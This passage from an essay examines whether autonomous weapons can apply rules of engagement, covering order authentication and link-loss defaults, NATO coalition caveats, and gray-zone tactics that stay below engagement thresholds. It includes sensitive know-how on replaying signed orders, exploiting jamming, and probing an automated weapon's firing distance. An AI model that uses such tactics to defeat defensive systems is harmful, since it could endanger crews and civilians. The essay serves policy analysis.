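The wording is also vague. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The rule's meaning depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable". Schieman had similar trouble with a rule for his young son, "Don't hit people." He probably meant that the boy should never hit anyone who wasn't physically harming him, but he couldn't list every exception. Adding "unless it is strictly necessary" would still have left the rule unclear.

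The third is that rules depend on one another. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, but a machine couldn't learn that from the sentence alone. Rules may also conflict in purpose without contradicting each other in words. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent, but ROE in some counterinsurgencies let soldiers fire at unmarked vehicles that appeared to be collecting the wounded, because fighters had used such vehicles to recover weapons. A program that checked only for the emblem would miss the conflict with the law's purpose, which is to protect the wounded.

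One objection to Schieman's argument is that commanders don't need a machine to understand the law, only to act in accordance with it. Schieman has some sympathy for this view, but he answers that a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks might learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, but not the ban itself. Nobody could be confident which rule it had learned until an unusual case arose.

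He also thought that trained systems coped badly with anything unlike their training data. That part of the argument is weaker now because language models have become much better at unfamiliar tasks. The doubt about which rule a system has learned remains, because a good record in ordinary cases isn't enough to predict what it will do in a rare one.

One reply is to have the machine enforce only the outer limits and let people judge the rest. Schieman's distinction between concrete and abstract rules supports this. A boundary or an expiry time is concrete enough to write in ordinary code without defining "reasonable", and engineers can read that code to see which rule it contains. The machine could block any shot outside a set area, after a set time or without a valid order, while a person decided whether a particular shot within those limits was lawful and wise.

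I find this division more convincing than an attempt to encode all of the ROE, but it has limits. A boundary doesn't protect civilians inside it. Even a simple check depends on accurate inputs. If an enemy feeds a drone false satellite signals that shift its apparent position by 3 kilometers, the drone will apply the boundary in the wrong place. And people can make the remaining judgments only if they can still communicate with the machine.

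### Old orders, forged orders and lost links

A crew that hears an unexpected order changing its status to weapons free can ask the controller to repeat it, and may recognize the controller's voice. A machine needs another way to check that the order is genuine and still in force.

A usable order would therefore state the issuer, area, weapons, start time and expiry time as well as the status, such as "free", and carry a serial number and a digital signature. The issuer creates the signature with a secret key, and the weapon uses a matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed the order and that nobody has changed it since. The weapon also has to check that the issuer is authorized to set the status for that area.

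An enemy could record a genuine "free" order on Monday and broadcast it again on Thursday, and its signature would still be valid. The serial number and expiry time let the weapon reject the repeated order, provided that the weapon stores the serial number of the last order it accepted and has a reliable clock. A signature also can't show that the officer meant to send the order, or that it was the officer who used the key.

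An expiry time limits the damage from an old order, but it also lets an enemy stop the weapon from firing by jamming its communications. Suppose headquarters sets weapons free at 14:00, valid until 14:30. The enemy begins jamming at 14:20, and at 14:25 headquarters changes the status to tight because friendly aircraft are returning. The weapon doesn't receive the change and treats unidentified aircraft as permitted targets for another five minutes. If each order lasted only five minutes and headquarters renewed it every minute, the permission would expire by 14:25. But the enemy would need only five minutes of jamming to end the weapon's permission to fire.

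A forged "free" order may kill friendly pilots, while a forged "hold" may leave a base undefended. A force could require two officers to sign any order that loosens the status and only one to sign an order that tightens it. An enemy who stole one officer's signing key could then forge a "hold" but not a "free". Getting the second signature would take time, which matters if a missile is already on its way.

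A weapon also needs a default for when the link fails. The table lists four possible defaults and what an enemy could gain from each by jamming the link.

| Default | Main benefit | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last status | The weapon goes on defending the area | The weapon doesn't learn that friendly forces have arrived |
| Change from free to tight | Unidentified friends and neutrals are safer | Attackers that the weapon can't identify get through |
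| Change to hold | The weapon starts no attack except in programmed self-defense | The weapon is mostly disarmed |
| Continue until a preset limit of area or time | The weapon can finish a planned task | The enemy can wait until the permission ends |

A crewed American battery uses the first default. Blycha and colleagues choose the last for machines, and have the commander set limits on area, time and type of target before launch. In their design, headquarters can also revoke a machine's authority and stop it, but the order takes effect only when the machine receives it. A drone out of contact would therefore keep operating within its limits even if its commander changed his mind after the link failed.

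The default could also depend on the target. A weapon might keep firing at ballistic missiles, which carry nobody, but switch to hold for aircraft. It would stay useful during jamming, though a pilot's life would again depend on the software not mistaking an aircraft for a missile.

Forces have reason to keep their defaults secret, because an enemy who knows them can plan its jamming around them. But friendly pilots returning through the area need to know which weapons may still treat them as targets.

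## Whose rules does a shared autonomous system follow in a coalition?

In a coalition, each government decides what its own forces may do. Human crews are mostly bound by their own country's rules, so a Romanian pilot obeys Romanian limits wherever he flies. It is less clear whose limits should apply to an automated air-defense system if one country owns the radar, another wrote the software and a third owns the interceptors, and no published NATO rule appears to settle the question.

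### Caveats and red cards

A national caveat is a limit a state places on its own forces within a coalition. Saideman and Auerswald, in *Comparing Caveats*, studied the caveats in the NATO-led force in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2009, using about 85 interviews with officials and officers. Senior NATO officers knew of 50 to 80 caveats. Some kept troops out of particular areas, some ruled out certain kinds of operation, and some forbade troops to fire unless someone had fired on them.

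Each contingent had an officer who held its "red card" and could tell the coalition's commanders that his country would not take part in an operation. Sometimes his instructions from home let him decide, but quite often he had to telephone his capital and wait for an answer.

Governments normally declare their written caveats to the coalition and the other contingents. They are less open about unwritten ones, which commanders may discover only in a crisis. More than one senior commander called unstated caveats "insidious". Saideman and Auerswald also describe "soft caveats", which units impose on themselves because they fear a political backlash at home.

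Unstated caveats would be a particular problem for a shared machine, because nobody can program a limit that a government hasn't admitted to or hasn't yet thought about. A human contingent can refuse an order that crosses such a limit when it is given, but software would carry it out.

### What caveats cost commanders in Afghanistan

Canada's early caveats required officers to ask Ottawa before risky operations, and an answer could take 24 hours or more. Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, who led the NATO effort in Kabul in early 2004, sometimes had to find another country's troops while Ottawa deliberated. General Rick Hillier, a Canadian who commanded the whole NATO force that year, could not overrule the colonel in charge of the Canadian contingent without calling Ottawa. Hillier began calling the contingent "CAN'T BATs", a pun on the abbreviation for a Canadian battalion.

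France let its training teams follow their Afghan battalions into other regions, but only after a call to Paris. According to Canadian officers, one team and its battalion arrived about 24 hours late after a mass prison break in 2008, and the delay hurt an important operation.

Germany mostly kept its troops in the north, so its trainers stayed behind when the Afghan battalions they trained went to fight elsewhere. It also added a remark to NATO's rules of engagement that barred lethal force "unless an attack is taking place or is imminent". The defense minister relaxed some of these limits in April 2009, apparently without telling the parliamentary defense committee, whose members were surprised to learn of it in July.

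Much of this evidence comes from officers who had reason to complain. German officials, for example, said NATO had never asked their troops to come to an ally's aid, but allied officers disagreed. The delays are easier to establish than their effect on the war.

Saideman and Auerswald trace caveats mainly to how countries are governed. In a coalition government, several parties have to agree before troops can go, and the reluctant ones demand conditions. Of the eight countries they list with coalition governments, only Denmark had loose caveats. A president or a single-party prime minister has to compromise less, so the tightness of the caveats depends more on who holds power. The United States, Britain and Poland had loose caveats, while Spain and Romania had tight ones.

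Canada fits the second half of the explanation. Its military chief until 2005, Ray Henault, had learned caution from the scandal in Somalia, where Canadian soldiers beat a prisoner to death. Hillier replaced him after years of frustration with tight limits, and let commanders act first and explain later. By 2007, one commander said he could make 99 percent of operational decisions himself.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on 16 countries. One of the eight cases counted as coalition governments is Turkey, though it had a single-party government from 2002 and tight caveats throughout. The claim about individual leaders is also hard to disprove, because researchers learned the leaders' attitudes from interviews after the caveats were known.

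*NATO in Afghanistan* (Auerswald and Saideman, 2014) extended the research to more than 250 interviews. It also uses the 2011 air campaign in Libya to argue that the same domestic politics operates elsewhere. Dutch fighters patrolled the no-fly zone but did not bomb targets on the ground. Germany, which opposed the intervention, withdrew its crew members from NATO's jointly operated radar aircraft in the Mediterranean. The aircraft carried no weapons, but the German government evidently thought that helping to operate the radar would involve Germany in the campaign.

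### American forces keep their own self-defense rules

Unlike caveats that restrict the use of force, the American version preserves a permission to fire. US commanders keep their own right of self-defense even when their units serve under a foreign commander.

When US forces work beside allies but stay under American command, they try to agree on common rules. If they can't, the US forces follow their own rules and tell the allies beforehand. An American battery could therefore fire at an aircraft that had shown hostile intent while the allied battery next to it waited for an actual attack.

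This right belongs to American commanders and their units, and it doesn't obviously extend to an American program running in an allied battery. But if an American crew operated a shared battery, the coalition could not set the software to block self-defense without contradicting US doctrine.

### Air defense on NATO's eastern flank

National caveats, the limits governments place on their own forces, became an air-defense problem in September 2025, when Russian drones and jets entered NATO airspace. Governments rarely publish these limits, so outsiders know more about what kinds exist than about which countries apply them. According to *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?* (Tidey, 2025), one country may let its pilots shoot at an object on radar readings alone, while another requires them to see it first. Countries may also restrict which weapons their fighters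 carry. Sweden was unusually open, and its defense minister said that the pilot or the ship's commander makes the decision.

The chair of NATO's military committee said that, depending on the threat, the decision might rest with the pilot or go up to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the American general who commands NATO operations (Defense One, 2025).

Less is public about missile units. Germany's parliament publishes its mandates for deployments abroad, and the mandate for the Patriot batteries sent to Turkey in 2013 ruled out using them to set up a no-fly zone over Syria. No comparable limits are public for most of the missile units on the eastern flank.

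It isn't certain how much harm these caveats did. Dutch F-35s under NATO command shot down several drones over Poland in September 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and NATO officials told reporters that caveats had not been a problem. But Tidey reports that in October NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said caveats "are holding us back". NATO leaders had discussed reducing them at a summit in 2006, with little result.

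The allies made more progress in 2026. In June, Digi24's *Aliații NATO vor să îi ofere comandantului Forțelor aliate din Europa*, relaying a Politico story, described a proposal to let SACEUR move equipment around the alliance and set its alert levels without formal approval. At their July summit in Ankara, the allies turned the Baltic air policing mission into an air defense mission. Lithuania's president said pilots could now destroy "objects that pose a threat", according to Reuters' *NATO upgrades Baltic Air Policing mission to air defence*. Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026) reports that the change took effect that month. Antena 3's *NATO trimite în România avioane F-18 din Spania, elicoptere anti-dronă, avion-cisternă* (2026) reports that the new framework also covers missile units on land and at sea, and counter-drone systems.

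Estonia's defense minister, Hanno Pevkur, explained the new procedure for stray drones in ERR's *Liitlaste piloodid saavad suurema otsustusõiguse Eestis õhuohtudele reageerimisel*. A control center first identifies the object, for instance by radar, and the pilot then identifies it by sight. Once someone confirms that damage on the ground can be avoided or minimized, the pilot may fire without contacting a national capital. NATO's air operations center in Uedem, Germany, has the authority to decide, unless a national restriction applies.

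A government can therefore still insist on being asked for approval. The main change is that political approval is no longer the default. A former head of Estonia's air force, interviewed in ERR News' *Former Air Force chief*, expects the details of the chain of command to remain classified.

NATO commanders may have had some of this authority before July. Two allied jets shot down drones in the spring of 2026, under the old mission, and Grosswald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, from a little-known outlet, attributes both decisions to NATO command. But in an older interview, *Providing a Clear Message* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a NATO general said that air policing jets had to return to national command before they could engage an aircraft.

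One of those shootdowns involved three countries. According to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence, Romanian pilots stationed in Lithuania shot down the drone over Estonia. The jet belonged to Romania, and any debris would fall on Estonia.

### One battery, three sets of permissions

Suppose a host country provides the radar for an air-defense battery on its own territory. A second country supplies the software that identifies contacts and selects targets, and a third owns the interceptors. These are their invented rules:

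- The host permits fire at drones and missiles on a radar track alone. It permits fire at a crewed aircraft only if a camera has confirmed the type and an officer approves.
- The software supplier permits the use of its program only against uncrewed targets, and only if an officer approves each shot.
- The interceptors' owner has the same rule as the host for crewed aircraft and permits fire at missiles on a radar track, but it wants a camera image before anyone fires at a drone.

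| Contact | Host (radar) | Supplier (software) | Owner (interceptors) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, radar track only | Yes | With approval | No | No |
| Drone, also seen on camera | Yes | With approval | Yes | With approval |
| Cruise missile, radar track only | Yes | With approval | Yes | With approval |
| Crewed intruder, radar track only | No | No | No | No |
| Crewed intruder, also seen on camera | With approval | No | With approval | No |

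The host would permit a shot in four of the five cases, and the other two governments would each permit a shot in three. All three would permit a shot in only two cases, and then only if an officer approves. On a cloudy night, when the camera shows nothing, the battery could fire only at missiles, a result that none of the three governments would have chosen for itself.

If the battery follows only the owner's rules, it may fire at the crewed intruder with an officer's approval. The supplier's software would then have selected an aircraft with people aboard, which the supplier forbids. The battery could also fire at a missile without the approval that the supplier requires.

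Under the international rules on state responsibility, a state shares responsibility if it knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act. Shooting down the intruder might be lawful even if it went against the supplier's policy. Domestic law may be stricter. In 2008, Germany's constitutional court ruled that German crews on NATO radar aircraft over Turkey in 2003 had needed parliament's approval, because their surveillance could have drawn them into the Iraq war.

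The treaty banning cluster munitions offers one way to distinguish working beside an ally from taking part in its use of force. Its members may fight alongside countries that still use these weapons, but may not use them or expressly request their use when the choice is theirs alone. A government that shares only a radar picture could similarly claim to be working beside an ally, though that claim would be harder to defend if the government's software chose the target.

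### Choosing whose rules apply

Applying the strictest rule in the coalition keeps every government from taking part in acts it forbids. The Thor nuclear missiles that Britain hosted from 1958 to 1963 are a precedent, since launching one required a key held by a British officer and another held by an American. Two keys suit a weapon that nobody wants to fire by mistake, but in air defense failing to fire can also kill people, and there is much less time to decide.

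In the earlier example, the battery had 40 seconds left to get permission after identifying the cruise missile. Asking three officers from different countries one after another, at 15 seconds each, would take 45 seconds. Asking them all at once would take 15 seconds, but one might not answer. If each officer had a 95 percent chance of replying in time, independently of the others, and silence counted as a refusal, the system would be blocked about 14 percent of the time even when nobody objected.

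The governments could instead approve categories of target beforehand. Pevkur said that Estonia had given certain authorizations in advance, and a shared machine could store such permissions. A red card holder would then act before the fight, by withdrawing his country's radar or interceptors from automatic use for a particular period. Combining every supplier's limits in a shared automated air defense is still a proposal. Blycha and colleagues' design, in which several officers' systems must all approve some engagements, is close to this.

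Applying the weapon owner's rules is closest to present practice, since national caveats already apply to a country's own jets and crews. It gives the operator one set of limits and makes responsibility easier to trace. But the limits can change when another country's weapons take over. Singsit (2026), in *Türkiye assumes Nato air defence mission in Romania*, reports that Turkey took over NATO's air defense mission in Romania from Spain in December 2026. If the two governments have different caveats, the same drone in the same place could be a permitted target one week and not the next.

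This approach also gives the software supplier no say once the battery is running. Suppliers often attach conditions to exports. In 2022, for example, Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition for Gepard anti-aircraft guns to Ukraine. Such conditions usually control who receives the equipment. To control individual shots, a supplier would need something more like a software lock.

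If the rules followed the territory, all forces in or over Estonia would apply Estonia's rules. Pilots and gun crews from six countries would then know what to expect of each other, and the government whose citizens could be hit by falling debris would set the limits. Part of this is established practice, because a host controls its own airspace and NATO's 1951 agreement on visiting forces requires those forces to respect the host's law. The host can generally forbid a foreign crew to fire but can't make it fire. Fully replacing the owner's caveats with the host's rules would be new.

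Borders make a shared autonomous system harder to program. A drone flying at 50 meters per second toward a border 2 kilometers away will cross it in 40 seconds, so a battery might launch an interceptor under one country's rules and hit the drone under another's. The software would have to check the rules at the launcher, at the expected point of impact and perhaps where the debris would land.

A coalition with enough equipment could also look for a combination of parts whose owners all permit the shot. Hillier did something similar when he used other contingents in place of the Canadians. If each part's owner has an even chance of permitting a given shot, independently of the others, a coalition with one radar, one program and one type of interceptor would have permission from all three owners 12.5 percent of the time. With three radars, two programs and three types of interceptor, all interchangeable,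 it could find a permitted combination about 57 percent of the time.

Each government's caveat would still apply to its own equipment. But a caveat meant to protect the people in the target would achieve little, because the system would keep searching for a combination of equipment that allowed it to fire.

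## How do adversaries operate below known engagement thresholds?

An opponent that knew the rules of the three-country battery in the last example would send its drones on cloudy nights, when the battery may fire only at missiles. Most limits on force create openings like this. Gray-zone tactics are hostile actions chosen to exploit them by staying below the point at which the other side's rules permit force.

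### Advancing without attacking

In "Advancing without Attacking" (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman describes how states in a crisis maneuver around each other's limits on force. Each side works out which actions would make the other shoot, then takes what it can without doing any of them. Altman is more interested in this maneuvering than in signaling. In the established view, as summarized by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, states signal their resolve, often through brinkmanship, to make their threats credible.

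In the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, each side stayed below the other's engagement threshold and left the other to decide whether to fire first. The Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin without shooting at anyone, so the Western powers would have had to force their way through. They flew in supplies instead, and the Soviet Union could have stopped them only by attacking transport planes.

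In a fait accompli, a state seizes something before its opponent can react, so the opponent must accept the loss or start a fight. *War on the Rocks* reports Altman's finding that since 1945 states have mostly seized small regions and then tried to avoid a war. *Salami Tactics* (2021), by Richard Maass, describes how a state can do this repeatedly, making gains that add up even though each is too small to justify major retaliation.

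A limit can have a gap because it covers gunfire but not water cannon, or because nobody can prove who sent a drone. Unclear borders also help adversaries. FPRI's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward* (2019) contrasts the poorly marked border at Doklam, in the Himalayas, with Korea's Demilitarized Zone, a clear line that is ill-suited to small land grabs. North Korea has instead used small-scale violence to test the alliance between South Korea and the United States, according to another *War on the Rocks* article.

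Announcing a clear threshold doesn't close these gaps. In 2018 slides that draw on Altman's work, the research company NSI calls a clear declared policy "no panacea" and often prefers tripwires, which are troops placed so that an opponent can't advance without attacking them. But tripwires can provoke the other side, and nobody can station troops around every shoal or in every block of airspace.

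### What the opponent has to learn

To stay below a threshold, an opponent needs to know which actions would draw fire. It also helps to know who can permit a shot, how long permission takes, and whether crews apply the rule as written.

Governments publish some of their engagement thresholds in laws and ministers' statements. Past responses reveal more, and an opponent can gather further evidence by sending a boat or a drone and watching what happens. If a drone returns safely, the opponent still doesn't know why the defenders didn't shoot it down. They may have lacked permission, failed to see it, or decided that it wasn't worth a missile. Each explanation implies a different threshold, so the opponent has to repeat the test under different conditions.

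Conversely, observers may conclude that an intrusion was planned to avoid drawing fire when the pilot was actually lost or the drone had been jammed. The evidence for deliberate calibration varies considerably across the cases below.

### Water cannon in the South China Sea

China claims most of the South China Sea, and its coast guard regularly blocks Philippine ships near disputed shoals. On 31 May 2024, Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. nearly stated a threshold when he said that a willful act that killed a Filipino would be very close to an act of war.

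On 17 June, Chinese coast guard crews carrying knives and axes rammed and boarded Philippine navy boats at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. President Marcos called this deliberate but didn't treat it as an armed attack, because nobody had fired a shot. The distinction matters because the US treaty to defend the Philippines applies to armed attacks.

The pattern continued in July 2026, when Manila reported that Chinese personnel had hit a sailor with a baton on the 20th. Three days later, a Chinese ship came within 50 meters of a Philippine vessel's bow near Scarborough Shoal and about half an hour later sprayed it with water cannon for more than two minutes, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Again Use Water Cannons on Philippine Coast Guard Vessel* (2026). The next day, another Chinese ship came within 23 feet of a Philippine government vessel and used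 its water cannon, and the Philippine vessel temporarily lost its satellite connection, according to TAG24's *Chinese ship clashes with Filipino government vessel in latest shock confrontation*.

China describes these actions as lawful policing and accuses the Philippines of provoking them. After a collision in September 2025, China said a Philippine ship had deliberately rammed a Chinese vessel, according to TRT World's *Chinese, Philippine ships collide near disputed South China Sea shoal*.

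Chinese crews have repeatedly used water cannon although their ships carry guns, which is fairly good evidence that they have orders to stay below a limit. They may not be able to do so reliably, because a jet of water can knock someone overboard and ships can collide, as a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard ship did on 11 August 2025 while chasing a Philippine vessel. A captain could therefore cross a threshold defined by a death without meaning to.

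The tactic hasn't always worked. The Philippines completed its supply mission on 23 July 2026 even though nine Chinese coast guard ships remained in the area.

### Iranian boats and a published distance

For years before the American campaign against Iran in 2026, small armed boats of Iran's Revolutionary Guard passed close to US warships in and around the Persian Gulf. On 15 April 2020, 11 of them spent about an hour crossing the bows and sterns of American ships, according to the US Navy, and one came within 10 yards of a coast guard cutter's bow. A week later, President Trump said he had told the navy to destroy any Iranian gunboats that harassed its ships.

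In May 2020 the US Navy warned mariners that it might interpret an armed vessel's approach within 100 meters of one of its ships as a threat. Officials said the warning didn't change the rules of engagement.

On 10 May 2021, 13 Iranian boats came within 150 yards (137 meters) of a group of American vessels in the Strait of Hormuz. The cutter *Maui* fired about 30 warning shots. The boats may have stayed outside 100 meters because of the notice, but one incident isn't enough to establish that. On 20 June 2022, an Iranian boat came within 50 yards of the patrol ship USS *Sirocco*, which fired a warning flare.

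The navy hadn't broken a promise, because its notice left the decision to the captain. Honest sailors could use the published distance to judge how far to stay away. But an Iranian officer, or anyone else, could conclude from the navy's restraint in the *Sirocco* case that the Americans wouldn't necessarily shoot at 100 meters, or even at half that distance.

### Attacks on craft without crews

Attacking an uncrewed craft lets a state hurt an opponent with less risk of retaliation. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4A drone that cost more than $100 million. The United States said the drone was over international waters, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace.

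The Iranian commander responsible, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that a crewed American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people aboard had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to shoot it down. If so, he chose the uncrewed aircraft, though it was more expensive, because destroying it was less likely to provoke retaliation. Trump planned a retaliatory strike but cancelled it, which suggests that Hajizadeh judged the risk correctly, but only narrowly.

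On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it, and one struck its propeller, so its operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States protested and released video of the encounter. Nobody had fired a weapon, which made the incident easier for both governments to contain.

Iran has also tried to take uncrewed boats. In August 2022, a Revolutionary Guard ship towed away a small American surveillance boat in the Gulf and let it go after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Days later, another Iranian ship took two in the Red Sea and returned them the next day. The American commanders had less obvious grounds to shoot than if the Iranians had seized sailors, because it is still unsettled how far self-defense covers a boat with nobody aboard.

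### Drones, jets and balloons over NATO countries

*NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that 21 drones entered Polish airspace on the night of 9 September 2025. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. Poland's operational commander had ordered his forces to act only against drones that could pose a threat, according to *Polish military engaged Russian drones over Poland* (MILMAG, 2025).

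Nine days later, three Russian MiG-31 fighters flew up to 10 kilometers into Estonian airspace and stayed for 12 minutes, according to *Russian fighter jets in Estonian airspace* by Szymański, Chmielewski and Menkiszak. NATO (2025) said they were armed. Allied jets escorted them out without firing. In 2015, Turkey had shot down a Russian bomber over an incursion that it put at 17 seconds, so Moscow couldn't infer a single NATO threshold from either case.

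States on the eastern flank began to change their rules, mostly for drones. Lithuania's forces could previously shoot at a drone only if it was armed or an imminent danger to objects important to the state. In September 2025, parliament voted to let the chief of defense order the destruction of any drone that broke his rules in airspace he had closed, as Sytas reported for Reuters. The new test depends mostly on the drone's position and whether it broke those rules, which is much easier to establish at night than the payload or purpose that mattered under the old test.

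Romania chose a graded procedure of identification, jamming and intervention, the details of which are secret, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Romania approves rules for shooting down Russian drones and aircraft*. The mission commander decides how to respond to military aircraft and drones, but the defense minister decides for unidentified civilian ones, according to Romania Insider's *Mission commander to decide on downing intruding military drones*. This could tempt an opponent to make a military drone look civilian so that the decision goes to the minister.

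On 26 February 2026, Germany's parliament gave its armed forces broader powers against drones, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026). Experts suspected that Russia was behind many of the drone flights, but the police often couldn't trace the pilots.

Smugglers in Belarus have exposed a different gap with balloons that drift into Lithuania and through the approaches to Vilnius and Kaunas airports. *Belarusian balloons prompt emergency situation in Lithuania* (Hyndle-Hussein and Kłysiński, 2025) reports 613 incursions in 2025, which disrupted 320 flights and affected 47,000 passengers. The Lithuanian government calls the incursions a hybrid attack. It closed border crossings in October, and Belarus responded by holding about 280 Lithuanian trucks.

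Lithuania declared an emergency on 9 December 2025, which brought in more military help. But it had no means of shooting the balloons down at the time, so legal authority to destroy them would have made little difference. The balloons were also very cheap for their senders to replace.

The best objection to treating all these incursions as probes is that the first targets NATO's Baltic air mission shot down, over Estonia in May 2026 and Latvia in June, were suspected stray Ukrainian drones, according to Sytas. Adevărul's *NATO trece de la poliție aeriană la un nou sistem de apărare* reports that Kyiv blames Russian electronic warfare for pushing its drones off course. If Kyiv is right, Russian interference with Ukrainian drones can test NATO's defenses, whether or not Russia intends it to.

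Drones can still spend some time in allied airspace despite the looser rules that the allies agreed in July. On 15 September 2026, Italian jets destroyed one that had been over Lithuania for about half an hour, according to ERR News' *Estonian minister* (2026). The Lithuanian military found explosives at the site, but the defense minister couldn't yet say whose drone it was, according to Bloomberg's *Nato jets shoot down drone that entered Lithuanian airspace from Belarus* (2026).

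On 11 November, NATO jets found another drone near Kaunas but held their fire because it was over a built-up area. They later failed twice to shoot it down, and it flew on into Latvia, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). A Lithuanian officer thought it might have strayed from a Ukrainian attack on Russia. Even if it had, an adversary reading the report would learn that flying a drone over towns delays attempts to shoot it down, and no change in engagement authority can safely remove that limit.

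### Taiwan and Japan

Taiwan changed its definition of a first strike in October 2022. Its forces had long said they wouldn't fire first, which meant waiting for China to launch missiles or fire artillery. After Chinese drones repeatedly flew over Taiwanese outposts that summer, the defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told legislators that any Chinese aircraft or drone crossing into Taiwan's territorial airspace would count as a first strike. He didn't say exactly how Taiwan would respond.

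China has kept pressure on Taiwan by flying aircraft outside that airspace, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. They regularly cross the median line of the Taiwan Strait, an unofficial boundary that Beijing doesn't recognize. In January 2026, Taiwan reported that a Chinese drone had crossed the declared 12-mile limit and spent eight minutes over Pratas, a small island that Taiwan holds in the South China Sea, flying too high for the weapons there to reach.

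Japan relaxed its rules in February 2023, after concluding that balloons seen over the country in earlier years had probably been Chinese. Its pilots could previously fire at an intruding aircraft only in self-defense or to avert an immediate danger to others. They may now also shoot down an uncrewed balloon or aircraft to protect people on the ground or the safety of air routes. The stricter rule still applies to crewed aircraft, so an opponent gets more protection by sending a pilot but also puts the pilot at risk.

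### Whether a machine is easier to probe

If a machine applies a fixed threshold, an opponent can measure it. Suppose a gun fires at any unidentified boat that comes closer than a set distance, and the opponent knows only that the distance is less than 2,000 meters. The opponent sends a cheap drone boat to 1,950 meters, then to 1,900, and continues in 50-meter steps until the gun fires. After at most 39 approaches and one lost boat, it knows the distance to within 50 meters. If it can spare more boats, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, which takes at most six approaches.

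A human crew's threshold is harder to measure than a machine's because the crew's decisions vary with the officer on watch, the news and the previous night's events. A pass at 500 meters that draws no response on Monday may draw one on Thursday. A machine responds to the same pass the same way each time, and perhaps so does every ship with the same software, so an opponent can probe one ship and use the result against the whole fleet.

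A machine's consistency also has advantages. Salami tactics work partly because people get used to each small step, as the crew of the *Stark* had got used to Iraqi attack flights. A machine would treat the hundredth approach like the first. It also wouldn't fire out of anger after a week of radio insults, or out of fear of looking weak.

This second advantage disappears if the machine learns from recent traffic. An opponent could fly the same harmless route every day until the software classified it as normal, then use the route for an attack. A fixed rule resists this better than a learned one, but an opponent can measure it more easily.

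A machine can't be angered into firing, but an opponent who knows its firing conditions can arrange for something else to meet them, such as a fishing boat with a disabled engine or a jammed drone from a third country. The opponent can then publish video of the strike. It can also send foam decoys until the defender runs out of interceptors. Lithuania's president said in May 2026 that cost wasn't the main concern when lives were at risk, according to LRT's *Lithuania ready to shoot down aircraft violating airspace, says president* (2026). But using up interceptors on decoys also puts lives at risk, because none are left to stop a real attack.

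Automatic enforcement therefore seems most useful when the defender is happy for the opponent to know the exact threshold. A gun that always destroys uncrewed boats within 500 meters of a tanker works like a tripwire, because the opponent can't hope that the crew will hesitate. A machine is a poor choice for applying a rule that depends on the opponent being unsure where the threshold is.

### What the countermeasures cost

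Secrecy is the most common answer to the problem. Romania outlined its procedure but classified the details, and Taiwan announced its line without describing its response. An opponent that doesn't know the threshold has to probe for it, which takes time, and it may lose some craft in the process. If a machine applies the threshold, it stays secret only until the opponent finishes probing, unless the defender changes the threshold more often than the opponent can measure it.

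Some of the harm from keeping the firing distance secret falls on captains who would have stayed outside it had they known it. An opponent who misjudges the distance may believe that the defender attacked without warning. Secrecy also makes it harder for parliaments to ask whether a rule is sensible. A government can limit these harms by publishing the distance at which it will start giving warnings and keeping secret only the distance at which it may fire.

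Graded responses such as flares, jamming, water cannon and escorts give a commander options between watching and using lethal force. In September 2024, Japan fired flares at an intruding Russian patrol plane for the first time, and the incident did not escalate. Similarly, a navy can answer water cannon with water cannon instead of giving way or shooting.

However, an opponent can learn the steps and leave just before the last one. If the defender always starts with a radio call, the opponent also knows that it risks nothing in the first part of each intrusion. Each step takes time and may reveal which radio frequencies the defender can jam. Jamming a drone over a town can also make it fall on a house.

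A machine could act by itself when a contact clearly met the conditions for engagement and refer doubtful cases to an officer, who could consider an ultimatum issued that morning or notice that a boat was full of fishermen. Probing would then be less useful, because the opponent would again be testing a person's judgment. But the opponent would have a reason to create doubtful cases, because the response to them is slow. If 30 drones arrived together and all were doubtful, the officer would fall behind and might start approving everything.

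The defender could also deliberately vary its response. If a system destroyed trespassing drones on a random 10 percent of visits, an opponent planning ten visits would face a 65 percent chance of losing at least one drone. That is a weak deterrent when the drones are cheap. It would be much stronger against crewed jets, but also much harder to justify.

Self-defense permits force only when it is necessary, and choosing at random whether to fire doesn't make killing a pilot necessary. A lawful system could therefore vary its behavior only within what the rules already allowed, by sometimes holding fire or by changing the order and timing of its non-lethal responses. Holding fire at random would make whatever the system was guarding less safe. Random fire would also be hard for an adversary to interpret. If nine of a government's drones returned and the tenth was shot down, the government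 would have to decide whether the policy had changed or the loss was due to chance, and it might prepare for the worse of the two.
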